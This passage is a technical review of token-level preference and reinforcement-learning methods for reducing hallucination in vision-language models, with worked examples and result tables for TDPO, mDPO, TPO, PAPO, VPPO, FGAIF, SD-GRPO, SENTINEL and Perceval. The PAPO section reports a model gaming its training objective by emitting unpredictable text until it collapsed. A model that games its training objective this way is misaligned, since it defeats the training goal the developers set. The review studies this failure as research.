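DPO already ties a model to its reference, but only through the probabilities of whole responses. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that in text-only models, this constraint doesn't prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. The end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, and a weaker constraint generally led to longer outputs. Longer image descriptions would tend to raise CHAIR_s.

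Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add a KL term for every token. They had noticed that during DPO, a model drifts from its reference faster on the worse responses than on the better ones. Their method, TDPO, subtracts this imbalance from the difference in scores:

loss = −log σ( score difference − β × [ KL on the worse response − KL on the better response ] )

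Each KL term is a forward KL, summed over the response's tokens. In the earlier DPO example, β was 0.1, the score difference was 0.139 and the loss was 0.626. If the model has drifted by 6 nats on the worse response and 2 on the better one, the correction is 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4, and the loss rises to about 0.83.

Training can lower this loss by increasing the drift on the better response, which is undesirable. A second version, TDPO2, therefore treats that drift as a fixed number and applies only part of the correction. Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on Pythia-2.8B, a small text-only model, with a data set of human preferences. They measured diversity as the entropy of 25 sampled responses.

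| Method | Accuracy (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4 | 3.20 |
| DPO with forward KL | 54.7 | 4.71 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1 | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3 | 4.92 |

Changing only the direction of the KL made the responses more varied but less accurate, which fits the idea that forward KL preserves alternatives. TDPO2 improved both variety and accuracy. It is uncertain whether this would help with hallucination, because the accuracy here concerns human preferences in dialogue, and some of the alternatives a vision-language model preserves are false.

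TDPO's penalty also protects less against drift than DPA's, which applies to any drift on its reference texts. If a model drifts by 6 nats on both responses, TDPO's correction is zero and the loss is the same as under DPO. *CHiP* (2025) applies TDPO's KL difference to multimodal models as one part of a larger objective.

Both methods apply one coefficient to all tokens, although only a few words in a response usually need to change. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that ordinary DPO wastes part of its permitted drift on words that don't affect the reward. The paper's proof treats the total permitted drift as fixed and assumes that weighting tokens by importance nearly eliminates this waste. In practice, all tokens share the same model parameters, so a change aimed at one word will affect others.

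*Se-DPO* (2026) varies the strength of the penalty by position. A lower coefficient at "cat" would allow a large correction there, while a higher one on the surrounding words would protect the grammar. This would address the preserved errors directly, but the method has to identify the words that need correcting, a problem that also limits the phrase loss.

### Training without the penalty

Reinforcement learning can also set the KL coefficient to zero. Training then doesn't need to run a frozen copy of the original model, and no KL penalty limits how far the reward can move the model away from it. If the original model's expectations cause the hallucinations, a penalty that preserves those expectations makes the hallucinations harder to remove.

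*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on a sequence of tasks. Removing the penalty did not lower the final average accuracy, so something else kept the model from forgetting earlier tasks. However, training without it became very unstable towards the end of the sequence.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes that reinforcement learning protects against forgetting. Vision-language models trained on a series of reasoning tasks still forgot earlier ones badly under standard methods. The paper attributes this to the usual KL penalty comparing the models on data from the current task, when the forgetting concerns data from earlier tasks. This could reconcile the two studies, because a penalty measured only on current-task data would do little to prevent forgetting, and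 removing it would do little harm. The paper instead proposes limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting at three model sizes.

By this reasoning, it makes sense for DPA to measure its penalty on reference texts from the model's earlier training. DPA also needs a penalty more than GRPO does, because it trains on text that another model wrote and has no limit on the size of each update. GRPO trains on the model's own responses and keeps each update small, which restrains drift even with β at zero.

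The case for dropping the penalty also depends on how good the reward is. A reward that counts only false objects encourages a model to write less, and a KL penalty is one of the few things that would limit this. Both studies are about forgetting, so they don't show whether a model trained without the penalty describes images more faithfully. A direct test would be to train one model on the same hallucination reward with β at zero and at several higher values, then compare CHAIR, coverage and caption length.

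## Rewarding words that depend on the image

Preference training can improve a model's hallucination scores without teaching it to use the image. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, and a second copy on the same pairs without the images. On MMHal-Bench, the second copy scored about as well as the first, or slightly better.

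A likely reason is that the better response in a pair often differs from the worse one in ways the model can detect without the image. For instance, it may be more cautious or describe a more ordinary scene. The model can then lower the DPO loss by learning to prefer such text regardless of the image. The experiment covers one small model and one benchmark, whose ratings also reward informative answers, so images may matter more in other cases.

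### Dependence and truth

Several methods try to fix this by measuring how much each word depends on the image. They run the model twice over the same text, once with the real image and once with a masked or noisy copy, and compare the two predictions at each token:

dependence = KL( prediction with the real image, prediction with the corrupted image )

Visual contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison while the model writes. Here, the comparison guides training.

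Suppose a model describes a beach photograph with the sentence "A surfer is carrying a red surfboard". The last column treats all other possible words as a single alternative.

| Word | Probability with the image | Probability without it | Dependence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| red | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.03 |

By this measure, "red" depends strongly on the image and "surfboard" hardly at all, because "surfboard" is likely to follow "A surfer is carrying a red" with or without the picture. The word may well be correct, though. The image may also have influenced it indirectly, by leading the model to write "surfer". The measure misses this indirect influence because both predictions start from the same text.

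"Red" may still be false. The board may be orange and only look red in the evening light, or the model may have picked up the colour of a nearby towel. In either case, the image caused the error. The divergence measures how far the image moves a prediction, whether towards a true word or a false one.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each word depended on the image in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and found that true words depended on it more, on average, than hallucinated ones. Position may explain part of the difference, because invented objects tend to come late in a caption, when the next word is easier to predict from the text already written. A difference in averages also can't show whether a particular word is true.

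The type of corruption also affects what is measured. Masking patches of a video tests whether a word depends on what the frames show, but testing whether it depends on their order requires something like comparing the video played forward and in reverse.

### mDPO: preferring the right image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues add two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares two images instead of two responses:

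image loss = −log σ( score of the better response with the full image − score of the same response with a cropped image )

The cropped image is a random piece that covers less than 20% of the original. The scores are those of DPO, so their difference can be rearranged as

β × [ log( P with full image / P with crop ) under the new model − the same quantity under the reference model ].

The loss falls when the better response depends more on the full image than it did before training. The term applies only to responses marked as better, so it should reinforce fewer false claims than one applied to everything the model writes.

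The second term keeps the better response from becoming less likely than it is under the reference model. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can make both responses less likely as long as the worse one's likelihood falls faster.

| Model | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 58 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
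| with DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage falls by 8 points, which suggests that the model avoids some errors by mentioning fewer objects, though Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the loss minor. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more convincing, because its CHAIR_s falls by 19 points while its coverage stays slightly above the original's.

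### Token Preference Optimization: a bonus for each token

mDPO scores the dependence of a whole response. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, score each token separately. Like visual contrastive decoding, their method, TPO, adds noise to the image and compares the raw scores:

s = raw score of the token with the real image − raw score with the noisy image.

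The method converts s into a factor c between 0.5 and 1.5:

- for tokens in the better response, c = 0.5 + σ(s)
- for tokens in the worse response, c = 1.5 − σ(s)

If the noise makes no difference, s is 0 and c is 1. Both the new and the reference model get such a factor, and the score of a response becomes

β × sum over its tokens of [ log( new probability / reference probability ) + log( new c / reference c ) ].

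The rest is ordinary DPO. The second logarithm adds a bonus when a word becomes more dependent on the image, and the bonus is larger for words that depended on it little before training. If training raises s from 0 to 2 for "surfboard", c rises from 1 to 1.38 and the bonus is about 0.32. If it raises s from 2 to 4 for "red", c rises only from 1.38 to 1.48 and the bonus is about 0.07.

Gu and colleagues' measurements fit this. On the reference answers of MMHal-Bench, the average s of nouns and adjectives rose from 1.83 to 5.72 during training, while that of all other words rose from 0.90 to 4.87. The method is meant to highlight the words most closely tied to the image, but it made nearly everything depend on the image, and the ratio between the two groups' averages fell from about 2.0 to 1.2.

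In the worse response, a higher s lowers c, which lowers the response's score and therefore the loss. Training therefore increases dependence on the image there too, which is odd for a false word. If there is no cat in the picture, "cat" should score lower with a clear view than with a noisy one, but the bonus rewards the opposite. The DPO part of the loss still makes the false word less likely.

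Even so, the bonus on worse responses helped. With ordinary DPO, 58.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on MMHal-Bench contained a hallucination. The rate was 56.3% with the bonus only on better responses, 53.1% with it only on worse responses, and 51.0% with both. Reversing both bonuses raised the rate to 64.6%. These comparisons don't test training that raises dependence on the image in better responses and lowers it in worse ones, which would make more sense for faithfulness.

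The main results come from training on 5,000 preference pairs:

| Model | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER yes-or-no F1 (%) | HallusionBench, original images (%) | HallusionBench, edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 74.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| with DPO | 58.3 | 82.1 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| with TPO | 51.0 | 85.0 | 41.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
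| with DPO | 28.1 | 90.0 | 67.3 | 49.3 |
| with TPO | 18.8 | 89.9 | 67.9 | 50.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 improved on edited images, where answering from memory fails, but not on the originals. This is what one would expect if the model relied more on the image. For Qwen2-VL, only the MMHal-Bench result changed much. That benchmark has just 96 questions, so the difference between DPO and TPO is nine answers.

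TPO still clearly beat DPO when Gu and colleagues set the noise to zero, which they attribute to small losses from converting the image to another format and back. If such slight damage is enough to produce the gains, they may not come mainly from separating words that need the image from words that don't. The share of attention that went to the image did rise, from 0.14 to 0.17, but in one of their examples a hallucinated "USB" also had high image attention.

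### Perception-Aware Policy Optimization: divergence as a goal

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to reinforcement learning. They first examined 200 wrong answers, mostly to mathematics and geometry problems, from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model trained with GRPO. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. GRPO rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward without reading the image correctly.

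Their method, PAPO, blacks out a random 60% of the image patches and adds a term to the GRPO objective. Training maximises the average over all rollouts and tokens of

advantage × limited probability ratio − β × KL( new model, frozen copy ) + γ × KL( with real image, with masked image ).

Training minimises the first divergence, which compares two models on the same image, and maximises the second, which compares one model's predictions on two images. Minimising the first is safe because it can't fall below zero, but the second has no upper limit.

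PAPO estimates the second divergence from the word the model wrote. If r is the word's probability with the real image divided by its probability with the masked one, the estimate is r − log r − 1. This gives about 0.004 for "surfboard" and 4.05 for "red". The usual form of the estimator inverts the ratio, which would give 1.09 for "red". The estimate is zero if r is 1 and positive otherwise, so a word the image makes less likely also counts as dependent.

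### How training exploits the goal

A model can increase the divergence without reading the image better. Suppose training leaves the probability of "red" at 0.70 with the real image but lowers it from 0.10 to 0.001 with the masked one. The divergence rises from 1.03 to 4.22 nats, but the description is no more accurate. The penalty against the frozen copy does not directly prevent this, because it applies to predictions with the real image.

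Too much weight on the goal made training collapse. For the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 47.9% under GRPO to 49.9% with γ at 0.02, then fell to 34.4% with γ at 0.04. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 without another safeguard. Blacking out the whole image also made collapse faster.

The collapsed 7B model inserted unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the goal by writing unpredictable text. Before the model fully collapsed, the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions rose for both the real and the masked image, and more tokens moved beyond GRPO's limit on the probability ratio.

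They tried four remedies. A stronger KL penalty against the frozen copy prevented the collapse, as did a penalty on the entropy of the predictions with the real image. Penalising entropy only with the masked image delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Penalising entropy with both images worked best, giving the 7B model an average accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 60.4% for the stronger KL penalty and 58.8% for GRPO. Even with both entropy penalties, training without the KL penalty still collapsed at a γ of 0.02.

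The headline gain of 17.5% overstates what PAPO adds. It comes from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the reference penalty, whose 7B model had collapsed. With an entropy penalty, DAPO reached 62.3%, only 0.9 points below PAPO. More than half of the 7B model's 2.9-point gain over GRPO comes from one of nine tests, which involves counting objects. Removing the reference penalty from GRPO raised the 7B model to 61.3%, and then adding PAPO raised it only to 61.5%. The same addition helped the 3B model more, raising it from 50.2% to 53.2%.

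Some direct evidence suggests that PAPO improves perception. Of 60 problems on which the GRPO model had misread the image, the PAPO model solved 41%, misread the image again on 24%, and made a different kind of mistake on 25%. But the tests score only final answers, so they don't show whether the PAPO model would invent fewer objects when describing an image.

### Dependence as a weight

Training can also use dependence to choose which tokens to update, without making dependence itself a goal. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called VPPO. The model writes eight rollouts per question, each earning 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. VPPO then measures every token's dependence on the image, using a version of the image with about half of its patches blacked out. It updates only the most dependent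 40% of tokens in each rollout, and makes somewhat larger updates for rollouts with higher average dependence.

Training makes "red" more likely if the final answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. "Surfboard" would probably get no update either way. The reward sets the direction of the change, so the model earns no reward directly by inflating the divergence.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight reasoning benchmarks. All versions had an entropy penalty, which makes this fairer than PAPO's headline comparison. Without the penalty, DAPO's output degenerated into gibberish.

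| Tokens that training updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| A random 40% | 54.8 |
| The 40% about which the model is least certain | 55.7 |
| The 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1 |
| The same, with weighting of rollouts (VPPO) | 57.5 |

Dropping tokens at random did almost no harm, and keeping those that depend most on the image helped, so the measure identifies useful tokens. VPPO takes about 10% longer to train than DAPO, but giving DAPO the same extra time didn't improve its score. The gain over DAPO was smaller for the 32B model (63.5% to 64.6%).

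Accuracy depends heavily on how dependence on the image is measured. When Huang, Qu and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the simple drop in the probability of the word the model wrote, accuracy fell to 50.3%. They explain that a single word's probability misses changes among the alternatives. That may not be the reason, because the KL estimator they name normally uses only the written word's probabilities too. A more likely reason is that the simple drop is negative for words that the image makes less likely, so these rank last, while the KL estimate can rank them near the top.

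Later papers disagree about whether to ignore the remaining tokens. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) supports concentrating on a few. It found that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens in responses to geometry problems accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence on the image. But in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026), training only on image-dependent tokens gave worse results than training on all tokens, because the model's reasoning suffered. That paper gives weight to both image-dependent and uncertain tokens, and *PEAR* (2026) combines the two signals in a similar way.

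Ye and colleagues replace VPPO's cut-off with gradual weights. They compress the dependence scores with a logarithm and rescale them within each response, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A token with a rescaled score I gets the weight

- I / 0.4 if I is below 0.4
- 1 + 2 × (I − 0.4) / 0.6 otherwise.

If "red" has the highest score in the response and the lowest score is about zero, "red" gets a weight of 3 and "surfboard" about 0.02. Because each score is compared only with others in the same response, some token gets a weight of 3 even in a response that hardly uses the image. A final step scales the weights to an average of 1, which keeps the total size of the update the same. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy than VPPO on seven reasoning benchmarks.

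*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) presents a method that compares each token's uncertainty and image dependence with the values typical of correct reasoning, because high dependence isn't always desirable.

Divergence can serve as both a loss and a weight in the same objective. In *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model learns to match a teacher model's predictions, and the loss at each token is the KL divergence from the teacher. The objective averages the loss separately over the 20% of tokens that depend most on the image and over the rest, then weights the two averages equally. Each token in the top 20% therefore counts four times as much as each of the others.

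Weighting words by how much they depend on the image still requires another signal to determine whether they are true. In VPPO, that signal is whether the final answer is correct. A rollout can reach the right answer even if it wrongly calls something "red" along the way, and the update then makes that false word more likely. Huang, Qu and colleagues note that they haven't tested the method on detailed captions. A caption has no final answer to check, so the reward would have to be based on whether the individual claims are true.

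## Rewards given segment by segment

Training can reward single claims by scoring a response in contiguous segments, such as phrases, sub-sentences or sentences. This is meant to improve credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response raised its reward and which lowered it.

### How one score misplaces credit

Suppose a model samples four captions of the dog photograph, each two sentences long. A true sentence scores 1 and a false one 0, and a caption's reward is the average of its two sentence scores. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages calculated from the whole captions, the first sentences, and the second sentences.

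| Rollout | First sentence | Second sentence | Whole response | First sentence alone | Second sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa." (1) | "A cat lies next to it." (0) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | "A black dog is asleep on a sofa." (0) | "There is a plant in the room." (1) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa." (1) | "There is a television in the room." (1) | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
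| 4 | "A black dog is asleep on a sofa." (0) | "There is a cup on the floor." (0) | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

The whole captions receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The first caption's reward equals the mean, so its true sentence about the dog and its invented sentence about the cat both get an advantage of zero. The same happens in the second caption, so the model learns nothing from half of its samples. Comparing first sentences only with each other, and second sentences likewise, gives the dog sentence an advantage of +1 and the cat sentence −1.

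The single score is noisy, but over many samples GRPO would still use it to make the true first sentence more likely. The two true first sentences have whole-response advantages of 0 and 1.41, or 0.71 on average, and the two false ones average −0.71. If the sentences are independent, scoring them separately mainly lets the model learn the same thing from fewer samples. The single score does lasting harm when false claims tend to accompany good ones. For example, if captions that mention a nonexistent cup also describe the rest of the room well, training keeps rewarding the model for mentioning the cup.

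Separate scores have a weakness too. If a model wrongly mentions a kitchen and this leads it to add a fridge, the penalty for the fridge applies only to the sentence about the fridge. With a whole-response score, part of that penalty also applies to the word "kitchen".

### Human corrections and trained reward models

RLHF-V, from 2023, relied on people to correct the false segments, which is accurate but expensive. Annotators rewrote only the hallucinated parts of about 1,400 responses, so each original and its correction form a preference pair that differs only where the model was wrong. RLHF-V's version of DPO also gives the changed words more weight than the unchanged ones. DPA later built its phrase pairs the opposite way, by adding errors to correct responses.

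FGAIF, the method of Jing and Du, replaces the annotators with ChatGPT and LLaVA-1.5, which split the text into atomic facts and check them. Every sub-sentence gets three labels, for existence, attributes and relations. A label is 1 if any fact of that type is false, 0 if all are true, and 2 if the sub-sentence contains no facts of that type. For example, "A black dog is asleep on a sofa" gets a 1 for attributes and a 0 for the other two if only the dog's color is wrong.

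These labels, for 3,500 MSCOCO examples, train three reward models, one per type of error. Each predicts its label at the last token of every sub-sentence. During reinforcement learning, the reward at that token is

reward = −( w₁ × existence score + w₂ × attribute score + w₃ × relation score ),

where the weights w set how much each type of error counts. All other tokens get no reward of their own.

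Jing and Du train the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in the text. A token's advantage depends on how far the later rewards exceed or fall short of that prediction. A false sub-sentence therefore lowers the advantage of its own words most directly, but it can also lower the advantage of earlier words that led to it.

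The table compares the full method with reduced versions and two earlier models. "One coarse reward" means a single reward model trained on AI labels in place of the three.

| Model | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | FaithScore (%) | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 9.1 | 22.0 | 88.9 | 76 | 216.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 4.6 | 7.0 | 89.3 | 68 | 58.8 |
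| FGAIF | 3.9 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 36 | 60.2 |
| without existence rewards | 4.7 | 6.8 | 89.9 | 56 | – |
| without attribute rewards | 4.1 | 6.3 | 90.3 | 45 | – |
| without relation rewards | 4.2 | 6.4 | 90.3 | 44 | – |
| one coarse reward | 4.7 | 7.0 | 89.5 | 60 | – |
| without reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 7.0 | 89.1 | 67 | – |

The comparison with LLaVA-7B greatly overstates the benefit of FGAIF's segment rewards. FGAIF's CHAIR_i is 5.2 points lower than LLaVA-7B's, but the version without reinforcement learning already scores 4.8%, so segment rewards account for only 0.9 points of the difference. That version scores almost the same as LLaVA-RLHF, probably because Jing and Du used the same base model. LLaVA-7B's responses are also more than three times as long as FGAIF's, which gives them more room for errors.

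LLaVA-RLHF-7B is a fairer comparison because its responses are about as long as FGAIF's. FGAIF's CHAIR_s is 0.8 points lower, or eight captions out of 1,000. The difference is much larger on MMHal-Bench, where FGAIF hallucinated in 36% of its answers, against 60% with one coarse reward. Although the benchmark has only 96 questions, the difference is about 23 answers. The FaithScore results are weaker evidence because the training labels were produced by splitting and checking facts in much the same way as FaithScore does.

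The coarse version uses one score per response where FGAIF uses one per sub-sentence, and one reward model where FGAIF uses three. Because both things changed, the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment. The reward for existence errors clearly matters, because removing only that reward raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 36% to 56%. Jing and Du could have isolated the effect of segments by keeping the three reward models and adding up their scores over the whole response.

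### SD-GRPO: comparing the same segment across rollouts

SD-GRPO, which Kim and colleagues published in June 2026, changes only how GRPO assigns the reward. It applies to tasks whose reference answer comes in parts, such as one caption for each panel of a figure. A reward function compares each part of the response with the matching part of the reference, and each segment gets its own advantage:

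advantage of segment s = (its reward − mean reward of segment s in the group) / standard deviation of those rewards

Every token then gets its segment's advantage. The last two columns of the first table use this calculation. The method needs no critic or extra rollouts, and with a single segment it is ordinary GRPO.

Kim and colleagues call the difference between the whole-response advantage and the segment's own advantage "credit misattribution". Their theorem gives its average square as

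2 × (1 − κ),

where κ is the correlation between the two advantages. For the first sentences in the dog example, the differences are −1, +1, +0.41 and −0.41. Their average square is 0.586, which matches the formula with κ at 0.707. If a response has S independent segments with equally variable rewards, κ is 1/√S. The misattribution then grows from 0.59 with two segments to 1.24 with seven.

The theorem also covers segment length. The error in the update is the misattribution multiplied by the segment's gradient, and the expected squared size of that gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that models with long reasoning should benefit most. This doesn't quite follow, because the same gradient multiplies the useful part of the update, so length alone doesn't make the error larger relative to the useful part. The objective also divides by the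 length of the rollout, which the theorem leaves out.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters described three, five or seven unrelated photographs placed side by side. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how similar a description is to a human-written one by comparing word vectors. SD-GRPO beat GRPO in every setting, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. With seven photographs, the 2B model scored 0.192 before training, 0.332 after GRPO and 0.357 after SD-GRPO. The gains were largest with seven photographs, as the theorem predicts. But the seven-photograph runs also had only 172 training steps, compared with 402 for the three-photograph runs. If segment scores mainly reduce noise, some of the difference might disappear with longer training.

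In the second experiment, models answered four questions about a group of charts, either directly or after brief reasoning. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when segment advantages replaced whole-response advantages. Dr. GRPO is a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Direct, GRPO | Direct, Dr. GRPO | With reasoning, GRPO | With reasoning, Dr. GRPO |
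|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.4 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +0.8 | −1.7 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.5 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

Segment advantages lowered accuracy in four of six cases when the model answered directly, but always raised it when the model reasoned first. The test set has 272 questions, so a one-point gain is fewer than three answers, though each figure is an average over three training runs. Reasoning was limited to 64 tokens per question, far less than current reasoning models write, so the result is weak evidence about very long reasoning.

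Whether segment advantages help may depend as much on the kind of answer as on the use of reasoning. They helped in 11 of 12 cases on the 89 questions that ask for several facts at once, which are scored by word overlap with the reference answer. This includes five of the six cases without reasoning.

The third experiment used scientific figures with two to seven panels. The captions of such panels depend on each other, since one may introduce a material or a method that the next takes for granted. Kim and colleagues therefore also tried a blend:

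blended advantage = α × segment advantage + (1 − α) × whole-response advantage

With α at 0.5, the true sentence in the first dog caption would get +0.5 and the invented cat −0.5. The table shows the rewards for the 4B model.

| Training | Reward for the whole response | Average reward per panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 0.382 |
| GRPO, whole-response reward | 0.416 | 0.392 |
| GRPO, average of the panel rewards | 0.403 | 0.392 |
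| SD-GRPO | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Blend | 0.420 | 0.404 |

The third and fourth rows best isolate the effect of credit assignment, because both versions use the same panel rewards but one averages them into a single score and the other keeps them separate. Keeping them separate gave better results on both measures. The blend matched SD-GRPO on single panels and had the best score for the whole response. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also chose the blend more often. For the 4B model, the blend's share of wins was 10.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's and 11.2 points higher than SD-GRPO's.

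These experiments test credit assignment more than hallucination. The rewards are based on similarity to a reference or an exact match with an answer. The GPT-4o judge received only text, so it could not check a caption against the figure. A similarity reward can encourage hallucination, as it did in Dai and colleagues' captioning experiment.

SD-GRPO also needs segments that correspond across rollouts. In a free description, the second sentence may be about a plant in one rollout and a cat in another. SD-GRPO would then compare an attempt to describe a small, unclear object with a sentence that names something obvious. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without natural segments would require a language model to divide the text first.

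### SENTINEL: the sentence where errors begin

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, avoid having to match segments by comparing candidates for the same next sentence. They first tested whether early errors lead to later ones. When they removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a caption, the following sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones than under ordinary greedy decoding. Removing hallucinated objects from the third sentence had a similar effect. This is better evidence that errors build on each other than the finding that invented objects tend to come late, because Peng and colleagues changed the earlier text and observed the result.

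Checking every sentence while the model writes is slow, so their method, SENTINEL, moves the checks into the preparation of training data:

1. The model samples several candidates for the next sentence, given the image, the prompt and the text so far.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions, and two detection programs look for them in the image.
3. An object counts as real if both programs find it and as hallucinated if neither does. If they disagree, the method ignores the object.
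4. A candidate with only real objects and a candidate with a hallucinated one form a preference pair.
5. The true sentence becomes part of the text, and the process starts again.

Training then applies DPO to each pair of sentences. The input includes the text so far, so the loss covers only the two candidates. Both candidates follow the same text, whereas most of DPA's correct and false phrases follow different words.

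Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs lowered the share of responses with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions. General ability hardly suffered, with accuracy staying at 58.2% on TextVQA and falling from 78.5% to 78.4% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images.

Peng and colleagues also varied the text that comes before each pair.

| Text before the training pairs | Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER: CHAIR (%) | AMBER: responses with a hallucination (%) |
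|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Hallucinated sentences | 14.3 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| The model's ordinary output | 8.6 | 3.3 | 15.6 |
| True sentences | 4.3 | 2.9 | 14.6 |

Results are best when the earlier text contains no hallucinations, which supports intervening at the first error, but most of the improvement remains even when it does contain them. The larger benefit seems to come from comparing single sentences that the model wrote itself. The exact wording of those sentences matters less. When GPT-4 rewrote them, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, although the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 32.6 to 31.3.

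The main results include neither coverage nor caption length, so they don't show whether the model learned to mention less. It might have, because the preferred sentences always mention at least one object from the earlier text, which could teach the model to elaborate on objects it has already named instead of adding new ones. Peng and colleagues chose such sentences because they preserved general ability better than sentences about new objects only, with an MM-Vet score of 32.6 against 31.6.

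The detection programs check only whether an object is in a still image. They can't determine whether one event came before another, and Peng and colleagues list long videos as a limitation.

### Perceval: false claims within a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a reward for the answer alone doesn't identify which step was wrong. A process reward model also scores the steps. These models are hard to train for mathematics because labels for single steps are expensive and some steps turn out to be right or wrong only later. Claims about what an image shows are easier to label because a labeller can check each one immediately.

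*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge, called Perceval. It takes an image, a question and a response, checks the response's claims against the image, and lists the exact text of the false ones. It was trained mainly on Qwen2.5-VL's responses to questions about finding objects in large images, in which a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had marked the errors.

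During GRPO training, Perceval's list changes the advantage of the words in those strings:

new advantage = advantage − α × |advantage|

All other words keep the advantage of the whole response. Min and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a false claim gets an advantage of +1.27 in a rollout with an overall advantage of +1.41, and −1.55 in a rollout with an overall advantage of −1.41.

The formula never reverses the direction of an update, so a false claim in a successful response still becomes more likely, though by less than the words around it. If the whole response has an advantage of zero, as the first two dog captions do, the false claim's advantage is also zero. In that case, SD-GRPO would separate the dog from the cat, unlike Perceval's formula. But the small adjustment limits the damage when Perceval wrongly flags a true phrase, which loses only a tenth of its credit.

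Min and colleagues used Perceval only on questions about perception and trained on the rest with ordinary GRPO. The table shows some of the results. V* contains questions about small objects in large images, MathVision contains competition problems with diagrams, and ChartQA contains questions about charts.

| Model | V* (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | MathVision (%) | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
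| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.7 | 63.4 | 21.4 | 83.1 |
| with GRPO | 80.1 | 62.1 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| with GRPO and Perceval | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 | 60.6 | 27.0 | 84.3 |
| with GRPO | 84.3 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 85.2 |
| with GRPO and Perceval | 86.4 | 67.4 | 30.9 | 84.4 |

On V*, ordinary GRPO produces most of the improvement. Perceval adds about six correct answers out of 191 for the smaller model and about four for the larger one. The gains on MathVision are more surprising, because the training on mathematics did not use Perceval. Min and colleagues attribute them to better perception, which reading diagrams also requires.

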